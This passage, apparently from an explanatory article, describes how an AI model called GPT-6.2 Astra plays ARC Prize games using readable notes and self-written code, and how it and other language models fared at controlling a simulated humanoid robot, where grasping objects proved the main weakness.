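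The notes are partly readable. Most people could work out that "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the player's position, load and direction. "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records a level and the rotation of a mechanism, takes more study. ARC Prize hasn't reported what happens when someone edits a note. But the notes are Astra's main memory in the Standard harness, so a false coordinate would probably change its next moves unless the screen contradicted it. If so, the notes would be better checkpoints than most written reasoning.

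Astra has used real symbolic tools in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened. A person could open the patrol program to see how Astra predicted the guards would move, or to correct a mistake. The symbolic programs do contribute to the result here, although the network wrote them. ARC Prize regards the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

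ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and Mike Knoop, one of its co-founders, wrote that there isn't yet enough evidence to call it that. With the Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

Tests with robots support that caution. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an evaluation from 25 November in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts at ten tasks. It could play a toy piano, and all nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put only five dishes into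 a dishwasher. Better software also helped in a separate experiment with real robot arms, where new controls raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 attempts in 10 to all 10, with no change to the model.

The main problem in the simulation was grasping. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers. A firm grip depends on many slight clues about weight, shape and slipping, which are hard to write down as commands. The simulated hands or the limited sensors may partly explain this. Even so, explicit code did worst at the kind of task for which weak constraints should be most useful.
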